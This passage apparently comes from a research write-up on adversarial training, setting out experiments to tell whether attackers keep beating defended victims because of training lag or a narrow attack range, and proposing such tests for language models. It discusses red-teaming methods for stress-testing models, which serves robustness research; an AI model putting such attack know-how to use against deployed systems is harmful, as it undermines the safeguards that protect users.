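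| Play every saved attacker against every saved victim | Old attackers become effective again against later victims | Old attackers keep failing, while new kinds of attack succeed |
| Train new attackers against victims saved throughout the run | Exploitability rises and falls | Exploitability stays high or falls slowly, even when the training attacker rarely wins |
| Slow the victim, but keep the attacker's network and starting point the same | Exploitability swings less | Little improvement |
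| Use a larger or more varied set of attackers at the same relative speed | The swings continue | Exploitability falls |

Wallace and colleagues tried a version of the second experiment in a controlled self-play run. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones against victims from every stage of training, which is hard to reconcile with a simple cycle. Wen and colleagues also played saved attackers against saved victims, and concluded that the game had stabilised at an equilibrium. That conclusion is too strong, because all the attackers came from the same run and may have missed the same weaknesses in the victims, as the success of outside attack methods suggests.

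The robot experiments of Gleave and colleagues also fit the second column of predictions better than the first, because the attacker that beat the retrained runner used a new method. The defended Go program is harder to classify, because training the old attacker further was enough to beat it. This looks like lag, except that the attacker was not training while the developer built the defence, so it could not have kept up.

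For language models, the most useful experiment still to be done would vary the attacker's relative speed and its size independently, then train several new attackers against each frozen victim. Periodically restarting the attacker during training would take less compute and would be a good first step. If the restarted attackers kept finding weaknesses that the old one had missed, the old attacker's narrow range of attacks would be the more likely problem, and slowing the victim further would waste training time.
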